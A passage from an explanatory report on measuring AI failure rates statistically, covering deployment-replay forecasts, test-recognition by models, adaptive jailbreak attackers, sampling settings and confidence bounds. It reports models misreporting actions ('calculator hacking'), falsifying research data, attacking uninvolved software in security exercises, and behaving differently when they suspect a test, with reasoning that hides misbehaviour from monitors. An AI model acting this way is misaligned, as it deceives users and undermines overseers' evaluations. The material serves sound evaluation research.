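The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates. They had registered a first version before the release and improved the simulation afterwards. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast that takes much less work, which assumes every rate stays where it was under the previous model. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). An earlier calculation had favored the simulation more (p = 0.20), partly because someone had entered one of the old rates as 74 instead of 267.7. The simulation did beat estimates derived from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't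 count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues attribute the failed hypothesis partly to a constant bias in the simulation and partly to the many rates that barely moved. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8. This is weaker support than it seems, because that forecast is bound to be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in exactly those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

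The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the prompts were then the same as in real use, so any gap beyond sampling noise had to come from the simulated environment. That gap explained most of the largest errors, including this one. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the live service's, which they have since fixed.

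By July 2026, OpenAI was using the method routinely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, for example, 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2, which suggests that the environment had improved. But the pipeline had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the card adds no new comparison of forecasts with what happened after release.

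Outside auditors have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay identified the better of two models 64% of the time. This accuracy is good enough for a rough idea of which failures are common.

Replay finds only failures that are frequent enough to appear in past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer. Old conversations also go out of date. In the study, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more over the weeks under the same model than it changed between releases, although system prompt updates may explain some of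 this.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently on prompts it classifies as tests, and the measured failure rate is then a weighted average of two rates. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and on 2% of all others. If it classifies 99% of test prompts correctly, the measured rate is about 0.12%. If it misclassifies 5% of prompts in real use as tests, the rate there is about 1.9%.

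Replayed conversations give a model few clues that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real traffic and tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conventional evaluations. However, a model that recognises a test when asked does not necessarily act on that recognition. In the coding and mathematics benchmarks, the model's reasoning contained no mention that its alignment might be under test, while in a set of tests for scheming it did so 26.8% of the time.

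Replay is less convincing for newer models working as agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using another language model to simulate outside tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

OpenAI responded by repeating its comparison without the tasks on which either model had voiced suspicion. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than its predecessor on all tasks (34 against 73) and about 57% fewer on the remaining tasks, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. Unvoiced suspicion still could, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, which makes a filter based on that reasoning harder to trust.

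Two outside evaluators were more cautious about their own tests of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra carry out a simulated research task 10,000 times and found falsified data in 17 runs, compared with 36 of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples from Astra contained expressions of suspicion, depending on how long the model reasoned. Given this much suspicion and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

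A model's suspicion that its environment is simulated can also raise its failure rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises in which it could attack uninvolved software projects. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, these counts overstate the danger. The institute does not rely on that explanation, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

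### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their prompts when a safeguard changes, so the distribution of attacks depends on the model under test. Suppose 100 attack prompts are in circulation and a new model resists 99 of them. A test that replays those 100 prompts gives an attack success rate of 1%, but once attackers discover which prompt still works, they all send that one, and the success rate of real attacks approaches 100%.

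Evaluators can specify an attacker instead of a list of prompts. For GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their approach over several turns. It reports how the result changes with the number of attempts, n, that the attacker gets. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the n attempts. This measure is the counterpart of an at-least-one-in-N rate for attempts that are not independent. OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers not used in its training, to see whether its resistance generalises.

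Such a figure holds for those attackers and that budget, and a more skilled attacker might do better. OpenAI calls its adaptive results for GPT-5.6 "directional rather than definitive", and notes that at a high budget the judge must be as reliable as the model. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of failing a 100-attempt test.

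The result also needs a date, because new attacks keep appearing. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for attacks that work across many requests before it released GPT-5.6, and it planned to continue automated attacks while the model was deployed. Even a proof that bounds harm over a stated prompt distribution covers only that distribution, and an attacker can send prompts from outside it.

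## Fixing the sampling settings and the number of samples

Two tests of the same model on the same prompts can disagree because one of them cut replies off at 512 tokens, left out the system prompt or ran without the safety filter. If a figure is meant to describe a deployed service, every setting that affects the text should match that service. The number of samples per prompt is an exception, because it depends on the quantity the tester wants to estimate and on the budget.

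### Settings that must match the deployment

If a service silently ignores the requested temperature, a tester who asked for temperature 0 will report a setting that never applied. A service that rejects the request at least alerts the tester. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. A user-made table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling parameters.

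A length limit can hide harm that comes late in a reply. On Claude Opus 5, the limit covers the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, so the model can use up the limit on reasoning and return no answer. A judge would probably label that blank reply harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured attack success rates fall as outputs get longer, and suggest that the judge's error rate changes with length.

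Defaults for reasoning change between model versions. A request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 and with it on Claude Opus 5. The default effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, is high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5. A test script that relies on these defaults therefore compares the models under different conditions. Its results can support a claim about what customers get by default, but not one about the models at equal effort. Setting the same effort level doesn't ensure equal amounts of reasoning either, since Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at a given level.

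Testers should leave safeguards on when the claim is about the service and turn them off when it is about the model alone. If the model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and a filter stops 95% of those, the service gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time. When Anthropic's service blocks a request, it returns a normal response marked "refusal", which a script could mistakenly record as an empty answer from the model. Developers can also set the service to pass refused requests to another model, and some of the recorded answers then come from a model the tester did not mean to test.

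| Setting | Value to use | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model and serving software | The deployed version, numerical precision and batching | Identifiers, software versions, hardware, dates |
| Temperature and truncation | The product's values, or the range users can choose from | Values requested, and whether the service applied them |
| Output length | The product's limit | The limit, whether it includes reasoning, the share of replies cut off |
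| System prompt | The product's text | The full text and the chat template |
| Reasoning mode | The product's level | The level, set explicitly, and the reasoning tokens used |
| Safeguards | On for the service, off for the model alone | Which filters ran, what they blocked, which model answered |
| Samples per prompt | Whatever the target quantity requires | The number, the random seeds, the rule for combining labels |

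### One greedy output against 10,000 samples

The number of samples can change a result more than any other setting. Angell and colleagues report full results for their 313 harmful requests on five small open models, drawing 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1.

| Model | Greedy output harmful | At least one of 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
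| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of samples. The share rose steadily as Angell and colleagues added samples, which suggests that repetition accounts for most of the increase. Apart from one tie, the greedy column ranks the models in the same order as the other column, but this ranking rests on very few cases: five requests for Llama-3.1-8B, three for Phi-4 and one for Olmo. The greedy column also doesn't indicate that Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 would end up 47 points apart, or that the order of the tied pair would depend on the number of samples.

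Scholten and colleagues had found a similar gap in models trained to forget particular information. Greedy answers suggested that the information was gone, but repeated sampling recovered much of it.

The experiment used 3.13 million outputs per model. Few testers can generate that many, and Angell and colleagues propose an estimator that needs far fewer. Most tests are limited to tens or hundreds of samples per prompt, and at those sample sizes the temperature greatly affects an at-least-one rate.

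### What temperature changes

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Huang and colleagues had found an attack success rate of 0.89. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p, but drew 49 outputs per request under each combination instead of 8. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every combination and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 outputs rose with temperature, k and p. On this evidence, a single attempt was about as likely to succeed under most settings, and the increase came from counting any success among many varied outputs. Huang and colleagues had instead concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable.

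Temperature can change one rate without changing the other because it affects how failures are distributed among the prompts. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 prompts always fail and the other 80 never do. The one-shot rate and the at-least-one-in-49 rate are then both 20%. At a higher temperature, the 20 bad prompts each fail 80% of the time and the other 80 each fail 5% of the time. The one-shot rate is still 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. But a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 49 attempts (1 − 0.95^49), so the at-least-one-in-49 rate rises to about 94%.

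The replication showed the same pattern. At higher temperatures, p fell for many prompts and rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as higher entropy, meaning that the per-prompt probabilities spread over more values instead of clustering at zero. The variance of p can still fall as entropy rises. In the example, it dropped from 0.16 to 0.09 as the prompts became more alike.

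The one-shot rate can vary with temperature. In the same study, the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat showed a clearer upward trend as temperature rose. Broadwater compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 on 90 prompts. The average failure rate changed little for three models but fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, and it made up 6.1% of that model's outputs at temperature 0, so most of the fall must come from fewer garbled replies. Neither the lowest nor the highest temperature is reliably the cautious choice, so a tester who cannot use the deployed temperature should test several.

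### Refusals that change with the seed

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and changing it gives a different draw from the same output distribution. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted December 2025) measured how often such changes alter a model's decision to refuse. Larsen ran 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks on four open models, at four temperatures with five seeds each. This gave 20 outputs per request from each model and 70,080 in total. A language-model judge labelled each output as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request "flips" if its outputs do not all get the same label.

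| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Flips across all 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Like an at-least-one rate, a flip rate grows with the number of outputs, so the last column is higher partly because it covers 20 outputs instead of five. Many flips are also between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Much of the instability came from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 outputs shared a label. In Llama 3.1 8B's results, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, and none of the 15 self-harm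 requests were.

Average harm did not rise with instability. The full compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), though Larsen suspects this is because the replies were less coherent.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so the first column of Larsen's results should be zero, but it isn't. Part of the reason is that the judge sampled at temperature 1 and sometimes gave different labels to identical texts, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5. The texts also differed between seeds. Llama gave the same text for all five seeds on 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 on only 17.6%.

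The texts differ because the server's load changes the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The rounding differences inside a model are usually tiny and matter only where two tokens are almost equally likely. But once the software picks the other token, it generates all later tokens from a different text.

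Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) to give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

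For safety labels, the effect seems to be real but small. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts on three small models in different batches at temperature 0. The automatic scorer reported changed labels on 0.51% of the safety prompts, but Kadadekar read 63 of the candidate cases and found only 17 genuine changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Kadadekar also retested 55 cases where the label had changed before. The label changed again in 22 of them with the standard serving software and in none with batch-invariant kernels. In a wider comparison of 15 models, the share of changed labels ranged from zero to 2.39%, so a tester cannot assume that a given model is stable. Kadadekar recommends testing on the exact serving software and batch setting the product uses.

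Deterministic serving slows generation. Thinking Machines needed 42 seconds instead of 26 for a batch of 1,000 short replies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the serving program SGLang. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so a run at a higher temperature can be repeated exactly. This is useful for audits, provided the tester uses a different seed for every sample of a prompt, because 300 samples drawn with the same seed would all be identical.

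Repeated outputs at temperature 0 on an ordinary server are a poor basis for statistics. Their variation comes from the server's load, and outputs drawn in the same minute may share that load, so 300 of them can't be treated as independent draws.

### Are ten samples enough?

Larsen also asked how many samples per prompt a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, he treated the most common label among all 20 outputs as the truth, drew smaller groups from the 20, and checked how often each group's most common label matched it. Single outputs matched 92.5% of the time, groups of three 95.1%, and groups of ten 97.8%. At a fixed temperature, a single output matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. He recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling across temperatures or deciding whether to deploy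 a model.

This advice answers the question of what a model usually does with a prompt. A prompt with a harm probability of 40% usually gets a refusal, so the method would count "refusal" as the correct label even though two in five outputs are harmful. For rarer harms, ten samples will normally miss the failure altogether:

| Per-prompt harm probability | Chance that ten samples include a harmful output | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one |
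|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 29,956 |

Larsen's ground truth, which is based on 20 outputs per prompt, has the same limit. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing a harmful output each time has an 82% chance of producing none in 20, and would then count as perfectly stable. Larsen also estimates that an attacker would need a median of two queries to get the first full compliance. That estimate covers only prompts that had already produced at least one full compliance in 20 outputs, so it misses failures too rare to show up in that sample.

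Broadwater's observation that failure estimates stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt comes from prompts and models with average failure rates of several percent, so applying it to rarer failures needs similar care. If the failure rate p is 0.1%, the estimate after 50 samples is exactly zero 95% of the time. That estimate looks stable, so a rule that stops sampling once the estimate stabilizes would stop there.

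### Dividing a fixed budget

Every judged output costs money. In Broadwater's tests, one took about 1,800 tokens, half of them for the judge. Suppose a tester can afford 10,000 outputs and wants the one-shot rate for a population of prompts. With K randomly drawn prompts and n samples of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

V/K + W/(K × n),

where V is the variance of p between prompts and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single output's label around its prompt's p. The budget fixes K × n, so only the first term depends on the division, and it shrinks as K grows. Suppose the average p is 5% and its standard deviation between prompts is 15 points, which makes V 0.0225 and W 0.025. The standard error is then 1.5 points with 100 prompts sampled 100 times, 0.5 with 1,000 prompts sampled 10 times, and 0.2 with 10,000 prompts sampled once. *Second-Order Response Laws for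 LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same trade-off in tests of judges: more items reduce the variance due to differences between items, while more repeats reduce only part of the noise from individual calls.

Sometimes the tester has a fixed list of prompts and cannot draw more. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 outputs. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the runs not carried out would probably agree too, and the confidence interval for the average over all 4,400 planned runs can be narrower. On recorded results from a coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower on average than those from sampling runs uniformly at random in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method suits common failures better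 than rare ones, because even with no disagreements among the 220 pairs, the simpler of their formulas leaves a margin of about one percentage point on either side.

Another approach takes more samples from the prompts where they are most informative. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes a small equal sample of every question, followed by extra samples in proportion to the standard deviation seen so far. This rule can miss rare harms, because a prompt with a p of 1% has a 90% chance of producing no harmful output in ten pilot samples. Its observed standard deviation is then zero, so the rule gives it no more samples. Fully adaptive rules can leave some prompts unsampled. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), one such rule had sampled only 26% of the prompts in a safety benchmark after generating as many outputs as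 there were prompts, and 76% after three times as many. An unsampled prompt's contribution to the estimate depends only on the prior assumption.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives each prompt a chance of being tested that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples it is expected to need. A prompt expected to need four times as many samples as another is half as likely to be tested. Because the tester knows these chances, they can correct for them in the analysis.

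For a budget of 10,000 outputs, a workable procedure is:

1. Run a small pilot outside the budget to check the settings, the share of replies cut off and the cost per judged output.
2. For a one-shot rate, draw 9,000 prompts, sample each once, and sample a random 1,000 of them a second time. Average the two labels within a prompt so that all prompts count equally. The pairs also show whether failures are concentrated. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, about 20 pairs will contain one harmful output and almost none will contain two. If 1% of prompts always fail, about ten pairs will contain two and none will contain one.
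3. For an at-least-one-in-N rate, sample every prompt N times and draw 10,000/N prompts. With N = 100 that means 100 prompts and a standard error of up to 5 points, so a large N requires a larger budget.
4. To find the worst prompts, give every prompt the same number of samples with half the budget. Spend most of the rest on the prompts that failed most often, with a guaranteed minimum for those that never failed, and keep about 1,000 outputs for fresh samples of the prompts that look worst.
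5. Write down the division, including any rule for moving samples, before looking at any labels. The guarantee that Cheng and colleagues prove for their repeated runs assumes that the tester chose them all in advance, and a design that reacts to early results needs its own proof.

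## Computing confidence bounds and sample sizes

Once the design is fixed and the outputs are labeled, the tester uses the count of harmful outputs to compute a bound on the probability of harm. The arithmetic is short, and most mistakes come from applying a correct formula to the wrong quantity or from choosing what to report after seeing the counts. All the bounds below apply to the probability that the judge would label an output harmful, so the judge's errors need a separate correction.

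### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose n independent outputs all have harm probability p, and the judge labels k of them harmful. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the largest p at which k or fewer harmful outputs would still have a 5% chance. It solves

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05, over j = 0 to k.

Statistical software usually computes the solution as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form to bound the share of attacks a safety filter misses.

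With no harmful outputs, only the first term of the sum remains. The equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Outputs, none harmful | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
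|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.62% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.368% |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0369% |
| 3,000,000 | 1.00 per million | 1.23 per million |

The last column is higher because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error rate equally between its ends, allowing a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is too low and a 2.5% chance that the lower limit is too high. The logarithm of 0.025 is −3.69, so the upper limit is about 3.7/n. Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided intervals. One of their examples uses 99% confidence, for which the upper limit after a clean test is 1 − 0.005^(1/n), or about 5.3/n. A claim that harm is rare needs only an upper limit, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, but the tester should choose before the test and state the choice.

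### How many samples to plan

To support a claim that p is below 1%, a tester needs 299 outputs with no failures. That plan is fragile. A model with a true p of 0.3%, comfortably within the claim, has only a 41% chance of getting through 299 outputs without a failure. A larger test can tolerate a few:

| Failures tolerated | Outputs needed for a bound below 1% | Chance of success if p = 0.1% | Chance of success if p = 0.3% |
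|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 71% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 80% |

For other small targets, the number of outputs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the bound, so a bound of 0.1% takes about ten times as many outputs in each row. The tester has to pick a row before starting.

Public test sets are too small for stricter claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight of them. Seven have at least the 299 prompts that a 1% claim requires, but the largest has 2,100, which gives a bound of 0.14% if there are no failures.

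### Why the normal interval fails near zero

Most introductory courses teach an interval of the observed rate, p̂ = k/n, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. If k is 0, the estimated standard error is also 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, gives the same interval, because resampling 100 harmless labels can only produce harmless labels.

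If the true p is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 outputs contain no failure and give that empty interval. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true value only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal interval on simulated benchmarks with true rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage is lower than this average when the true rate is near zero, because the average includes many rates near 50%, where the normal interval does well. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal one, and regard Clopper-Pearson as wider than necessary.

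This advice is good for estimating a model's accuracy, but a safety bound based on no failures needs the extra width of Clopper-Pearson to guarantee its stated confidence level. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound for 0 failures in 100 outputs is 2.63%. If the true failure rate p were 2.7%, all 100 outputs would be harmless in 6.5% of tests. The Wilson bound would be too low in each of those tests, so it would be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

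### What a Bayesian interval adds and assumes

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for p and updates it with the labels. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and k of the n outputs are failures, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Given the prior and the labels, p has a 95% probability of lying below the posterior's 95th percentile. A confidence bound doesn't support this kind of probability statement about p.

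After 100 clean outputs, a prior that treats all values of p as equally plausible gives a limit of 2.92%, almost the same as Clopper-Pearson. The Jeffreys prior, another common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 1.9%. If the tester also counts 998 clean outputs from an older model as though the new one had produced them, the limit is 0.27%, but it was already 0.30% before the new model produced any outputs. A reader who sees only the 0.27% cannot tell that nearly all the evidence comes from the older model. A report that gives a Bayesian limit should therefore also state the prior and the limit that the prior alone would give.

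Bayesian methods are also flexible. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* gives each prompt its own posterior and samples from all of them to get a distribution for any summary, such as the average, the worst prompt, or the number of prompts above a threshold. For GPT-4o-mini on 100 harmful requests, the method gave a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A single run could show only that the model fails to refuse some requests. The posteriors describe only those 100 requests, because the method treats the list as fixed.

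### One hundred prompts, fifty samples each

A tester draws 100 prompts at random from some source, samples each 50 times and finds no harmful output among the 5,000. The result supports two quite different bounds.

Take first the average harm probability over the 100 prompts in the test, written p̄. The prompts may have different values of p, so the textbook formula for a single p does not obviously apply. The chance of a completely clean test is the product of (1 − p_i)^50 over all 100 prompts. For a given average, that product is largest when all the p_i are equal, because the logarithm of 1 − p curves downwards. Hence

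P(no failures) ≤ (1 − p̄)^5,000.

If p̄ were above 1 − 0.05^(1/5,000), or 0.06%, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be below 5%. So 0.06% is a valid 95% upper bound on p̄, however unevenly the risk is spread over these prompts. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on predictions for clinical decisions, uses the corresponding inequality for tests with some failures, which lets a tester apply Clopper-Pearson to the pooled failure count in those tests as well.

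Now take μ, the average harm probability over all the prompts the source could produce. This is the one-shot rate for new prompts. A randomly drawn prompt passes its 50 samples with a probability equal to the average of (1 − p)^50 over the source. Since (1 − p)^50 is never larger than 1 − p, that average is at most 1 − μ. The 100 prompts are independent draws, so

P(no failures) ≤ (1 − μ)^100.

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. The number of samples per prompt has dropped out.

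More repeats cannot lower that bound without further assumptions, because the source may be like model B's, where some prompts always fail and the others never do. If 2.95% of the source's prompts always fail, 100 random draws miss all of them 5% of the time, however many times each drawn prompt is sampled.

The repeats support a stronger claim with the same 2.95% bound. The test is clean with probability (1 − R(50))^100, where R(50) is the probability that a new prompt produces at least one failure in 50 samples, so 2.95% also bounds R(50).

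An assumption about the prompts can lower the bound on μ. If every prompt in the source had the same p, the 0.06% bound would also apply to new prompts. If the tester could justify assuming that no prompt fails more than 10% of the time, the bound would be 0.30%, set by the worst case, in which some prompts fail exactly 10% of the time and the rest never fail. The clean test doesn't support either assumption. A tester who wants a 0.06% bound for new prompts without assuming anything about p should draw 5,000 prompts and sample each once.

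A Bayesian analysis can go wrong here in the opposite direction. Suppose it gives each of the 100 prompts its own independent uniform prior. After 50 clean outputs per prompt, each posterior has a mean of 1/52, or 1.9%, so the average over the prompts is also estimated at 1.9%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.6% to 2.3%. The analysis would rule out an average below 1% even though the model had produced no harmful output in 5,000 attempts. This happens because the prior sets the expected rate of harmful outputs at 50% for every prompt independently. A hierarchical model avoids this by using all the prompts together to estimate how p varies. Bowyer and colleagues found that such a model was the only method they tried with correct coverage for grouped questions in small tests. With no failures, though, the labels contain almost no information about how p varies, so the result depends largely on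 the prior for that variation.

### Clustering and the design effect

The gap between 0.06% and 2.95% is an extreme case of clustering, which occurs when observations in the same group (here, outputs from the same prompt) resemble one another. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes such a test as a two-level model in which the benchmark draws a prompt with its own p, and the language model then draws several outputs with that p.

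Let r be the correlation between the labels of two outputs from the same randomly drawn prompt. It equals the variance of p between prompts divided by μ(1 − μ), the total variance of a single label. Averaging m independent labels would divide the variance by m. With correlated labels, each of the m also shares some variation with the other m − 1, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

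1 + (m − 1)r.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative about new prompts. In the budget example with an average p of 5% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, r is 0.47, so the 10,000 outputs from 100 prompts sampled 100 times each are about as informative as 209 independent ones.

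For the test with 100 prompts and 50 samples each:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Zero-failure bound from that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 847 | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 2.95% |

The first and last rows match the bounds derived above. The middle rows are rough because the design effect describes only variance. Sources with the same r can differ in how often they produce a test with no failures. For an r of about 0.1, the proper bound is 0.30% if the bad prompts all fail 10% of the time and the others never fail, and 0.17% if p follows a beta distribution.

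A clean test also gives no estimate of r, because r is estimated from variation in the labels and all 5,000 are identical. The value has to come from other data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well that works for ordinary benchmarks. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, uses templates to generate many versions of each school mathematics problem. Qiu compared 100 problems from 100 templates with 100 problems from 10 templates, ten from each. The standard deviation of a small model's score rose from 2.65 to 9.24 percentage points. The usual interval, which assumes independent problems, stayed the same width, and the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

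Qiu then estimated r on separate pilot questions and got 0.74, so the design effect for ten versions per template is about 7.7. Multiplying the interval widths by its square root, 2.8, brought coverage on the clustered designs back to between 93% and 98%. Estimating the correction from the clustered test itself worked less well. Resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage with 10 templates. On a coding benchmark with all 40 tasks from one software repository, resampling repositories never produced an interval containing the true score.

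Safety tests have the same structure when a tester writes ten rewordings of each request or translates each into ten languages. Each request is then a cluster, and the number of different requests limits the precision. Qiu found that the correction was inadequate for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage on the most clustered design was only 76%. An at-least-one-in-N rate therefore needs its own check. Qiu also found that r is specific to the model and benchmark, so a value from an older model may not suit a new one.

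*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to language model testing. The method multiplies the deviations from the mean for each pair of results in the same cluster and adds these products to the ordinary variance. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as answers to separate questions. Quoting 0.06% for new prompts makes this mistake. When every output is harmless, all the deviations are zero and so is the clustered standard error, so a test with no failures needs the exact argument from the previous section.

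### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in it. In the example above, 0.06% bounds the failure rate that corresponds to benchmark accuracy, and 2.95% bounds the one that corresponds to generalized accuracy.

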